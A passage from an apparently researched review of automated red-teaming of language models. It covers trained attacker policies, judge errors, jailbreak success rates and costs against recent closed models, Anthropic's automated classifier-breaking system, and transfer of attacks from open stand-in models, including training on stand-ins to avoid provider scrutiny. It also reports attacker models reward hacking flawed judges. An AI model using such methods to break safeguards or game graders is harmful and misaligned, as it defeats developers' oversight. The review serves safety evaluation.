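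Prompt injections gave a fairer test, because success was judged only by each goal's question. The success rate rose from 2% without training to between 32% and 42% with it, and the trained attacker's attacks were nearly as varied overall as the untrained attacker's. This is good evidence that a prompt policy can learn to divert closed models, at least those of 2024, towards many different goals.

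### Goals that were not in the training

A developer may want to test for a new danger without training a new attacker. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA built an attacker with eight billion weights that takes a new goal as a sentence in plain English. A large model expands the sentence into specific examples and suggested approaches, and the attacker writes the attacks. During training, the large model also wrote a list of criteria for each goal, which a judge model used to score the replies.

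The researchers trained the attacker on 15 goals, most of them kinds of offensive language, then tested it on six unfamiliar ones, all related to software. One was to make the target write code that relies on a software package that doesn't exist, which can create a security hole. Training raised one version's success rate from 34% to 85% on the familiar goals and from 21% to 29% on the unfamiliar ones. Another version reached 38% on the unfamiliar goals.

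The attacker had therefore learned something general, but most of the improvement was specific to the goals it had practised. The two sets of goals also had different judges, a language model for the familiar ones and simple pattern-matching programs for the unfamiliar ones. On some unfamiliar goals, both the trained and the untrained attacker scored zero because the large model's expanded description no longer matched the program's pattern. The test targets were open models with 8 and 12 billion weights, so the results don't show how well the attacker would do against a leading closed model.

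After training, the model's successful attacks were on average slightly more alike than those of the untrained model. An extra reward for variety helped in some runs but made training unstable, and other runs collapsed. A different approach is to leave the attacker untrained and choose its instructions more carefully. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose the instructions and found more successful and more varied attacks than with random choices.

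### How a good judge gives a bad count

All these systems depend on an automatic judge, and even a fairly accurate judge can greatly overstate the success rate when real successes are rare. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts, of which 2%, or 20, really succeed. A judge that catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the failures will flag 18 of the 20 successes and 49 of the 980 failures. Only 18 of those 67 flags, or about 27%, are correct. The measured success rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

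*Agentic Security* (2026) gives the general formula, which follows from Bayes' rule:

share of flags that are real = *pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, *c* is the share of successes that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. The paper estimates that the simple pattern-matching judges supplied with most red-teaming tools catch about 90% of successes but wrongly flag about 30% of failures. If 2% of attempts succeeded, only about 6% of these judges' flags would be correct. If 40% of attempts succeeded, about 92% of the flags from the judge in the example would be correct. The same judge's flags therefore become less reliable as the target gets safer.

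Overall accuracy hides the problem. The judge in the example classifies 949 of the 1,000 attempts correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would classify 980 correctly and find no faults. *AdversaBench* (2026) warns of a similar problem when researchers compare judges. If nearly all the cases belong to one category, two judges can agree most of the time but hardly more often than they would by chance.

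Real judges make errors on this scale. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave the same 1,040 replies from two open models to eight automatic judges. One of the researchers also labelled every reply by hand and found 48 successful attacks. The table shows the results for four of the judges.

| Judge | Real successes caught, out of 48 | False flags | Share of flags that were real |
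|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 82% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 60% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 22% |

On one of the two models, OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 replies that the human had not counted, and 32 of these appear to have been refusals. The service received only the reply, and a refusal that mentions a bomb contains some of the same words as dangerous advice. *Agentic Security* describes the same mistake in its own testing tool, where most of the reported jailbreaks were refusals that quoted the request. Beutel and colleagues had used OpenAI Moderation to reward and grade their attackers, though on replies from a different model.

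Some disagreements between judges come from different definitions of success. A search for refusal phrases counts any reply that doesn't refuse as a success, including an obvious joke, while other judges require text that could do harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The choice of judge can reverse a comparison. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama 2 easier to attack than Llama 3, OpenAI Moderation rated Llama 3 easier, and the human labels showed little difference. Those labels came from one person, and another might have labeled the replies differently.

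### Training on the judge's mistakes

False flags inflate the count of successful prompts in a one-off test, and in training they also change what the attacker learns, because it is rewarded for prompts that did not work. In the example, 49 of the 67 rewarded prompts, almost three-quarters, had not worked.

Random mistakes by the judge do little lasting damage. A kind of prompt that never works would earn an average reward of 0.05, all from false flags. One that works 30% of the time would earn about 0.31, with 0.27 from real successes and 0.035 from false flags. Training would still favour the prompt that works, although the noise would slow it down.

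Judges' mistakes usually follow a pattern, though, which the policy can learn. Suppose a harmless question leads the target to a polite refusal full of alarming words, and the judge counts 60% of these refusals as successful attacks. That question earns an average reward of 0.60, about twice as much as the real attack. As training moves the policy towards the harmless question, the measured success rate climbs to 60% while the true rate falls to zero. This is called reward hacking, which means learning to raise a score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker may earn its reward by finding weaknesses in the grader instead of the target.

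In early experiments, Padmakumar and colleagues trained attackers on a single goal, with a fixed pattern-matching program as the judge. The attacks were simpler and reward hacking was more common than in the later system, which used many goals, each with its own criteria. A trick that exploits one judge is less useful when the criteria vary from goal to goal.

Choosing attacks by their score can have the same effect without any training. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines several published attacks on four open models, using 6,642 human-labelled replies. One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 slightly different attempts and keeps the reply that the judge scores as most harmful. With so many attempts, it will often find a reply that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. On one model, this attack appeared to be the most successful, but after a correction for such errors it was the least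 successful. More rounds of optimisation also did not consistently produce replies that people rated as more harmful.

The paper's title refers to its finding that four widely used judges were right only slightly more often than chance on difficult cases. The researchers labelled only replies that another automatic judge had flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. They then balanced the set between harmful and harmless replies. The judges would do better on an ordinary mixture, but an attacker trained against a judge will tend to produce difficult cases, so the low figure may be more relevant for training.

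### Human checks and extra judges

People can correct the count with fairly little work. In the example, reading the 67 flagged replies would reveal the 18 real successes. Reading a random sample of the flags would also work, because multiplying the measured success rate by the share of flags that are real gives a corrected rate, here 6.7% × 27%, or 1.8%. This is below the true rate of 2% because the judge missed two successes, which people could find only by reading the other 933 replies. Human checks are therefore much better at removing false alarms than at finding missed successes. Perez and colleagues recommended using an inaccurate classifier only to pick out candidates for further checks.

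People can't score every attack during training because there are too many; the three runs in Tava's first study produced 110,592. A developer can instead check samples between runs, correct the judge and train again. People will also need more knowledge to judge the risks of what more capable models write, as OpenAI notes in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024).

Adding a second automatic judge helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If both judges in the example had the same error rates and an attempt counted as a success only when both flagged it, they would flag about 16 real successes and between two and three false ones, so 87% of the flags would be real. But if the second judge repeated half of the first judge's false flags, there would be about 24 false ones, and only 40% of the flags would be real.

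Studies of other judging tasks suggest that model judges often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, but if their mistakes had been independent, this would be expected on less than one item in the whole test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and found that differences in model family or prompt style did not explain the shared errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found the same problem in judgments of harm, with judges nearly unanimous and consistently wrong on some types of request.

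An extra judge may be more useful outside the reward. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) uses a separate model to estimate how reliable the first judge is. The separate model checks each reply in several steps, without seeing the first judge's verdict. A developer could run such a check during training. If the success rate rises according to the judge that supplies the reward but stays flat according to the other, the attacker is probably learning to fool the first judge. The check would miss any mistakes that both judges make, so someone would still have to read a sample of the replies.

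## How often automated attacks succeed against current closed models

Automated attackers still get some harmful answers from leading closed models. In the most detailed public tests of 2026, the attacker was a language model that searched for working prompts without having been trained to do so. Trained attackers have scored higher, but against closed models that are now out of date. Automated attack is therefore a real threat, but it is unclear how much a cheap trained attacker adds to it.

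### A search across 7,826 harmful goals

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence reports testing two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, in June. The tests used 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories, including fraud, malware and copyright infringement. The attacker was an open model with 32 billion weights, modified so that it would not refuse. It ran on local hardware, queried the targets through an API and received only their text responses.

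Franco tested four families of attack. In a tree search, the attacker writes several prompts for a goal, keeps those whose replies score best and writes variations on them. In step-by-step rewriting, it revises a prompt after each failure. Persuasive rewording makes a single attempt without feedback, and a fixed disguise makes the same mechanical change to every goal. None of these methods changes the attacker's weights, so Franco tested search, not a trained prompt policy.

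A fast scorer picked out possible successes, and each was confirmed if at least two of three judge models from different companies voted for it. Tree search was the strongest attack family, succeeding on 901 goals against Opus 4.8 (11.5%) and 477 against Fable 5 (6.1%).

Franco has since replaced these figures. One of the three judges had confirmed 99–100% of the replies it saw, so a reply needed only one more vote to count. The revised study uses five judges from five companies and requires four of them to agree. It also adds Fable 5.1, which came out after the first round.

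| Attack family | Opus 4.8, June | Opus 4.8, revised | Fable 5, June | Fable 5, revised | Fable 5.1, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 11.5% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Step-by-step rewriting | 8.0% | 7.7% | 4.3% | 4.7% | not run |
| Persuasive rewording | 3.7% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.18% | 0.17% | 0.04% | 0.04% | not run |

The rates for tree search and persuasive rewording are shares of all 7,826 goals. Step-by-step rewriting covered only about half the goals, and a software fault cut the Fable 5 run short, so that row is not comparable with the others. Each goal went through six fixed disguises. The revised count includes 1,315 harmful replies from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1.

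Fixed methods of disguising harmful requests rarely work any more. Almost 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 produced 80 successes. An attacker that uses the model's replies to revise its next attempt succeeds much more often, and a prompt-writing policy also makes such revisions during training.

The newer Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 against both attacks tried on it, and a single persuasive rewording succeeded 18 times as often. Franco had also switched to a newer attacker model by then, which may explain part of the increase, and considers only the direction of the change reliable. On child-safety goals, however, the success rate of the tree-search attack fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, which a stronger attacker would not explain. Anthropic has since released newer versions of all three models.

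Much of Fable 5's advantage came from returning no text, which it did in 44% of the tree-search and rewording attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. When Franco counted only the attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Success rates for persuasive rewording still varied widely between models, at 3.1% against Opus 4.8, 0.7% against Fable 5 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1.

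Franco says the study does not model system prompts, monitoring or output filters, all of which would lower the success rate in practice. But Anthropic's safety classifiers may have caused some of the empty replies. Tree search succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity goals against Opus 4.8 but only 0.6% against Fable 5, and Anthropic had said it expected to block even legitimate penetration testing on Fable 5. The results for Fable 5 therefore probably reflect some filtering as well as the model's own training, and the published figures don't separate the two.

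### What training adds to search

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes RL-Hammer, an eight-billion-weight attacker trained to write prompt injections. Training used about 99,000 attempts per run and raised the attacker's success rate on 100 test goals from 0% to 98% against GPT-4o and from 0% to 72% against GPT-5. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on a seven-billion-weight attacker that had 120 attempts at each harmful goal. Training it between attempts raised its average success rate on four target models from 55.9% to 72.4%. On GPT-4.1 mini, the only closed model of the four, the rate rose from 70.2% to 86.3%. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 mini.

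Red-TTT is the better evidence that training helps, because the trained and untrained attackers had the same number of attempts. Repeated attempts still helped more than training did. A single attempt on GPT-4.1 mini succeeded on 12.8% of goals. Allowing 120 attempts by the untrained attacker added about 57 percentage points, and training added another 16.

The gains from RL-Hammer look larger, but the comparison is less fair. Wen and colleagues compared their trained attacker with the same model before training, which had not had 99,000 attempts to search. Their attacks also had different goals from Franco's, and a simple program could judge whether they succeeded. Diverting GPT-5 with a prompt injection reveals a serious failure in the model, but it does not show that the same attacker could get instructions for making a weapon.

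A search starts over with each goal, while a trained policy can apply what it learned to goals it has never seen, as RL-Hammer did with its test goals. Training is therefore most useful to an attacker who has many goals and of little use to one who has a single goal.

Training is also slower against a well-defended target, because more groups of attempts contain no success and are wasted. Persuasive rewording succeeded in 0.4% of attempts against Fable 5. At that rate, about 97% of groups of eight would be wasted, compared with about half at Fable 5.1's rate of 7.6%.

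### A strong model as the attacker

Another alternative to training a small attacker is to have a very capable model find the attacks. Anthropic has tested this on its own safeguards. Between April and September 2026, it paid outside testers for ways to get past its classifiers against biological weapons. It then ran an automated system on the same eight questions against three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 question-classifier pairs. Anthropic says the system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. The system needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human testers had weeks or months.

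In November, Anthropic publicly described this system under the name Anvil. Further results appear in 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement. Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel, each adapting its requests to the target's replies. It relies mainly on Claude's general reasoning and ability to carry out long tasks, supported by good tools.

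In one test, attackers tried to make a protected model reveal its hidden reasoning. Anvil got its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200. The worst leaks each side found were about equally serious, so Anvil's advantage was in speed and coverage.

Anvil also got protected models to carry out cyberattacks in a simulated environment. It succeeded on all 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours on each. Outside experts tried 22 of the combinations and reported success on 11. In nine of those successes, they had used a less protected model to write or run some of the code, which Anthropic did not count as a full success. Most tasks took Anvil 100 to 1,000 messages without the safeguards and 1,000 to 10,000 with them.

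These results are weak evidence of how often attackers with fewer resources would succeed. Anvil used a frontier model and tools for probing the classifiers' scores, and Anthropic had no reason to suspend its own accounts. Outsiders could not simply ask Claude to do the same job, because when Anthropic turned on the attacking model's own safeguards, they blocked up to 97% of sessions, 85% of them at the first request.

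An outsider could use an open model instead, as Franco did, but would probably do worse. Anthropic found that Anvil's success rate generally rose with the capability of the Claude model behind it. This suggests that the gap in ability between attacker and target matters, although 智东西 gives no figures. RL-Hammer shows that training can partly make up for this gap, since its attacker was far less capable than GPT-5. Anvil shows that the weaknesses exist and that software can find them quickly. Such attacks will become cheaper if open models reach the level of the Claude models that Anvil uses.

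No study has directly compared a small trained attacker with an untrained frontier model on the same goals with the same number of attempts. The closest comparison used harmless tasks, and in it Singhal and colleagues' small trained prompt writer beat two frontier models on two of the three sets of problems.

### Why success rates from different tests do not compare

The figures in this section range from 0.04% to 98%, mostly because the tests differ. A model's average depends heavily on the mix of goals in the test. Franco's list includes weapons and malware, but about a fifth of it is in a category covering medical, legal and financial advice. Tree search against Opus 4.8 succeeded on 3.3% of the goals about intellectual property and 18.6% of those about child safety.

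The judges can change the result even more. Franco kept every judge's verdict and recalculated the combined rate for tree search and persuasive rewording under different rules:

| Votes needed, out of five | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| Three | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| Four | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Five | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Opus 4.8 looks weaker than Fable 5.1 under the loosest rule but stronger under the strict ones. Requiring all five votes gives low rates partly because one judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, labeled only 20% of the replies harmful, while the other four labeled 58% to 67% harmful.

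The panel confirmed only 15.5% of the replies that the fast scorer had flagged in the step-by-step attack on Opus 4.8. Judged by the scorer alone, the attack would have had a success rate of about 49% instead of 7.7% and would have looked three times as effective as tree search. The panel reviewed only flagged replies, so the count may leave out some real successes that the scorer missed.

Franco has not had people check a large sample of the judges' verdicts. In a small sample of unanimous verdicts on Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the replies opened with a refusal or a warning and then gave the harmful content anyway. Anyone who read only the first lines would have marked those verdicts as mistakes.

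Tests also differ in what they count as an attempt. A tree search in Franco's study could send many prompts and still count as one attempt. Cisco, the network equipment company, compared single prompts with longer conversations on 15 models. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 2.2% of single-prompt attacks and 11.2% of conversations, while GPT-5.4 failed in 2.7% and 24.7%. All three of Amazon's Nova models failed less often in conversations than on single prompts, so no standard correction would convert one rate into the other.

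Success rates also depend on settings and safeguards. In Cisco's test, conversational attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast had a success rate almost 45 percentage points lower with reasoning mode on than with it off. Customers may not know which settings an application uses, and researchers don't always know which filters were running during their tests.

Two attacks with the same success rate can also differ in how much harm they enable, because a jailbroken model may give worse answers than usual. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. A successful attack on a stronger model is therefore likely to yield more useful help.

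### What a thousand attempts can do

A low failure rate protects a model only if attackers make few attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 2,000 (0.05%) chance of succeeding. The chance that the model resists 1,000 attempts in a row is 0.9995^1,000, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one success is about 39%. With 10,000 attempts, it is over 99%.

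Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some goals are much easier than others. Suppose 5% of attempts succeed on one goal in 100 and none succeed on the other 99. The average success rate is still 0.05% per attempt. But with 1,000 attempts at each goal, the attacker would almost certainly reach only the easy one, which is 1% of the goals instead of the 39% expected if every attempt independently had a 0.05% chance.

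The untrained attempts in Red-TTT show the same effect. Single attempts on GPT-4.1 mini succeeded 12.8% of the time, so the formula predicts success on practically every goal after 120 attempts. The attempts actually succeeded on 70.2% of goals, because some goals were far harder to achieve than the average suggests.

Franco's tree searches had up to three steps. In the June results for Fable 5, 247 of the 477 successes came in the first step. That is more than half, compared with about a third if successes had been equally likely to come at any step. Attacks on the easy goals succeeded early, and each further step added fewer successes.

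The success rate can also change during an attack. It rises if the attacker learns from its failures, which is the purpose of training between attempts, and falls if the provider notices the failed attempts and restricts the account. The formula is therefore useful for showing why a small percentage shouldn't be trusted, but it doesn't predict well what any particular attacker will achieve.

### How cheap an attack can be

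*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, describes a July test of four models with a toolkit that automatically combined known jailbreak techniques. The researchers looked for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as attacks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. They then estimated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find one.

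An attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every field tested cost $58, and one for hacking alone cost $24. An attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro also succeeded for less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These prices are out of date because all four models now have successors, but they show how much protection varied between models on sale at the same time.

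The result for Fable 5 is compatible with Franco's, because an attack can succeed on 5% of goals, each with its own prompt, even if no single technique works on most of them. The lack of a universal jailbreak is therefore less reassuring against a trained prompt writer than against someone who copies a method from a forum.

FAR.AI's prices also assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert who learned from the successful attempts could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. A prompt policy automates some of that learning, which suggests that training would help, though FAR.AI did not test a prompt policy.

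A training run of 99,000 attempts, as in RL-Hammer, would cost about $4,800 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, assuming a thousand input tokens and a thousand output tokens per attempt. Account enforcement is therefore probably still a greater obstacle than cost.

For many purposes, an attacker doesn't need to break a well-protected closed model. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a test by Scale AI, a company that evaluates models for developers. In September, the company sent six models 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. An open-weight model performed worst, giving harmful help on 44% of the prompts. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. These were single prompts written by people, so the results don't measure resistance to automated attacks, but they do show how much help is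 available without automation.

A cheap trained attacker is therefore most useful to someone who needs a capability that only the best-protected closed models have. Neither RL-Hammer nor Red-TTT tested that case on a model current in late 2026.

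## Whether a policy trained on one model works on another

An attacker can avoid most of the cost and scrutiny of training against a closed model by training against a different one. The attacker can run an open model on rented hardware, where failed attempts cost little and no provider sees them, then send the closed model only the prompts that worked. The model used for training is called a stand-in model, and success on a model that played no part in the training is called transfer.

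Transfer also makes training affordable for honest users and helps providers judge how far a weakness in one model is likely to affect others. In *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a Latent Space podcast episode from June 2026, Zico Kolter warned that failures could be correlated because everyone uses the same few models. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, and sits on OpenAI's board.

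An attacker can reuse either a finished prompt or the policy that wrote it. A finished prompt is fixed and may depend on a quirk of the stand-in model, whereas the policy can write new prompts for the new target. The policy may do even better if it can see the target's replies.

### Advice on harmless tasks

Asawa and colleagues trained their advisors with cheap models, then used them to advise stronger ones without further training. On tax returns, an advisor trained with GPT-4.1 mini raised GPT-5.2's score from 67.2% to 85.6%. On translation from Kalamang, an advisor trained with GPT-4o mini raised GPT-5's score only from 46.2 to 47.8. On software bugs, an advisor trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash cut Gemini 3 Pro's average number of actions by 17%, from 31.7 to 26.3, with no loss in the share of bugs fixed. The paper's abstract gives a cut of 24.6%, but that matches the result for Gemini 2.5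 Flash, which went from 19.1 actions to 14.4.

A simple ratio shows how much of a gain carries over:

transfer ratio = gain on the new target ÷ gain on the training target

A ratio of 1 means the new target gained as much as the training target, and a negative ratio means the advice did harm. On tax returns, the training target, GPT-4.1 mini, gained 12.0 points and the new target, GPT-5.2, gained 18.4. The ratio is 18.4 ÷ 12.0, or about 1.5, so the advice seems to have helped the new target more.

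But the test had only 25 returns, so each one is worth 4 points. If GPT-4.1 mini had gained one more return and GPT-5.2 one fewer, the ratio would be 14.4 ÷ 16.0, or 0.9. The result suggests the advice helped GPT-5.2, but it can't show which model benefited more.

The table gives the ratio for other harmless tasks, including the logic puzzles on which Singhal and colleagues trained a prompt writer with gpt-oss-20b. All gains are relative to the target's performance without the policy.

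| Task and training target | Gain in training | New target | Gain on new target | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns, GPT-4.1 mini | 12.0 points | GPT-5.2 | 18.4 | 1.53 |
| Translation, GPT-4o mini | 12.7 points | GPT-5 | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| Translation, GPT-4o mini | 12.7 points | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.39 |
| Program faults, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.7 fewer actions | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.4 | 1.15 |
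| Program faults, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.7 fewer actions | GPT-5 | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| Logic puzzles, gpt-oss-20b | 16.8 points | gpt-oss-120b | 12.3 | 0.73 |
| Logic puzzles, gpt-oss-20b | 16.8 points | GPT-5 nano | 1.2 | 0.07 |
| Logic puzzles, gpt-oss-20b | 16.8 points | Claude Haiku 4.5 | −1.7 | −0.10 |
| Logic puzzles, gpt-oss-20b | 16.8 points | GPT-5.4 nano | −2.7 | −0.16 |
| Logic puzzles, gpt-oss-20b | 16.8 points | Gemma 4 26B | −3.4 | −0.20 |

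A low ratio can mean that a model had little to gain, rather than that the advice failed. In translation, the advice seems to have brought the three models to about the same level (45.8 for GPT-4o mini, 45.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 47.8 for GPT-5), and GPT-5 was nearly there without it. GPT-5 also had little to gain on the program faults, because it needed only 8.1 actions without advice. The ratio also depends on the unit. For Gemini 3 Pro, it is 1.15 when both savings are measured in actions but 0.69 when they are measured as percentages.

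An advisor trained with one company's model can also help another company's model. An advisor trained with GPT-4o mini to meet users' preferences for review length raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average reward from 0.433 to 0.836. GPT-4o mini reached 0.94, higher than both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on this task. Asawa and colleagues say that an advisor helps the model it was trained with most, because it learns wording that suits that model.

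Singhal and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Outside the training target's family, one model gained slightly on average and three lost slightly, even though the writer saw ten of each new target's own attempts before writing a prompt. Singhal and colleagues write in their abstract that the writer improved models six times larger than its training target, including some from other families, but the only target of that size was gpt-oss-120b, which belongs to the same family as the training target, gpt-oss-20b.

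The two studies may differ because their policies give the target model different kinds of help. A note on the meaning of a Kalamang word is useful to any model that doesn't know the word. Singhal and colleagues believe their prompts work mostly by guiding the target's reasoning, and models differ in how much guidance they need. In their test, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a large reasoning budget, while gpt-oss-20b ran at its lowest reasoning setting.

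The trained writers transferred somewhat better to a new task than to new families of models. On deduction problems that none of the three had been trained on, their prompts scored between 53.0% and 54.4%, compared with 50.0% for the untrained writer's prompts and 59.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Attacks tried on new targets

These results probably overstate how well attacks carry over, because providers train their models to resist jailbreaks but not tax advice.

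*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Andy Zou and colleagues, popularized the idea that attacks transfer between models. They used software to search for strings of text that broke the safety training of open models, and reported that some of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots. Meade, Patel and Reddy later tested such strings on 13 open models and found that transfer between them was inconsistent (*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, 2024).

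Trained attackers give mixed results too. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) reports that an attacker trained on one open model averaged 80% success on familiar targets and 72% on unfamiliar ones. Training on two model families raised the success rate on an unseen third family to almost 90%. Part of that improvement may come from the choice of test, because the third family was Qwen and the single-model attacker had also done well against a Qwen model.

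Leading closed models seem less vulnerable to prompts developed on another model. *JailBound* (2026) tested prompts developed on an open model with 14 billion weights and found that they transferred least to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, more to Google's Gemini models, and most to several open models.

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr studied transfer between closed models in *Learning to Inject* (ICML 2026). Their system, AutoInject, trains a policy with 1.5 billion weights to write prompt injections. For the transfer tests, they trained the policy on GPT-5 nano and reused the finished prompts on other models, so the results show how well those prompts transfer, not how well the policy can write new ones.

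With one fixed goal and 16 banking tasks, the injections succeeded 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o mini, 7.9% on GPT-4.1 nano, 2.5% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a second test, with eight combinations of task and goal, the rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 55.8%. The gap between 1.7% and 55.8% on the same model shows how much a small test depends on the choice of tasks. Under attack in the second test, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed only 6.7% of its users' tasks, compared with 50% without an attack, so a user would probably have noticed that something was wrong.

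In the same experiments, RL-Hammer's policy, trained on GPT-5 nano, succeeded between 0% and 25% of the time on the other models. All of these targets are small or old, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models on sale in late 2026.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found in *GPT-Red* that a capable attacker may adapt to each target instead of looking for attacks that work everywhere. They trained an early version of their attacker against nine fixed models. When they tried each successful attack on the other eight models, it did not always work. Such an attacker can still be dangerous to a new model if it can query that model and adjust, but the provider can then see the failed attempts. GPT-Red also prepared an attack on a live agent by practising in a simulation, which avoids exposing failed attempts to the provider if the simulation is accurate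 enough.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, gives a more alarming account. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, an interview from September 24, 2026, reports that he described jailbreaks found on small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". CyberScoop's summary doesn't name the models or give success rates. Fredrikson co-wrote the 2023 paper with Zou, so he may have been describing that work. Gray Swan tests models for the leading developers and has probably seen results it can't publish, but it also sells protection against such attacks.

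### Why prompts carry over

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and developers often train small models on the answers of larger ones, a practice called distillation. Models with similar training may represent requests similarly, so a prompt that works on one may work on another.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this explanation on 20 open models from three families. They gave each model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which prompts had the most similar internal representations. They counted two models as similar if these groupings agreed. They then ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model. Between very similar models, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a fairly good guide to its success on the other. Jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar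 models, so similarity is not the only cause.

A correlation like this could have other explanations, such as similar safety training within a family. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity directly. They trained one open model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless questions, and repeated this with two more pairs. The models in each pair became more similar internally, and prompts that were strong against the imitator then worked better against the original. The original received no harmful requests during this process. This is the best evidence that similar training causes transfer, though the researchers did not try it on a closed model.

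Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, found that among 82 models from 24 providers, those that behaved similarly tended to share weaknesses. Similar behaviour was also a better guide than a shared provider for choosing which model's defence to borrow. A developer can therefore use transfer too, by checking its model for faults found in similar ones.

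Another explanation is that ordinary language transfers between models better than odd strings of characters. Asawa and colleagues attribute their advisors' transfer partly to readable advice, and any capable model should interpret a sentence explaining a tax rule in much the same way. The strings from the 2023 work often make no sense to a reader, and Wallace and colleagues say such methods have difficulty transferring. But none of these studies compared readable and unreadable prompts while keeping everything else the same, and Singhal and colleagues' prompts made three of the new targets slightly worse despite being readable.

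### Why they fail

Differences in safety training are the best-tested reason a policy fails on another model. Meade and colleagues found that models trained to prefer better answers over worse ones were extremely hard to break, even when the search for an attack ran directly on them, while models trained only to imitate good answers were highly vulnerable. A policy trained on an imitation-only model may therefore learn tricks that have no effect on a preference-trained one. The models in the study may have differed in other ways too, but the gap in vulnerability was large.

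A policy can also adapt too closely to one target. Wallace and colleagues report that attackers trained against a fixed model did worse on unseen models than attackers trained alongside a model that was also improving. They give no figures for this comparison.

Safety classifiers are another likely obstacle, because a stand-in usually has none, so training against it doesn't reward a policy for getting past them. This explanation is plausible but nearly untested. Chen and colleagues suggest that a filter added by a reseller explains AutoInject's low success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they did not compare results with and without the filter. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) notes that providers keep the details of their input filters private, which makes it hard to judge the underlying model. A provider could settle the question by running the same transferred prompts on its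 own model with the classifiers on and off.

The stand-in may also be too small. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that image-based attacks built on a seven-billion-parameter model barely affected two frontier models, and that the size of the stand-in matters. The researchers lacked the resources to test a stand-in of frontier size. A small stand-in doesn't always prevent transfer, since advice for GPT-4.1 mini also helped GPT-5.2, but it may lack particular weaknesses that a large model has.

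### What a fair test needs

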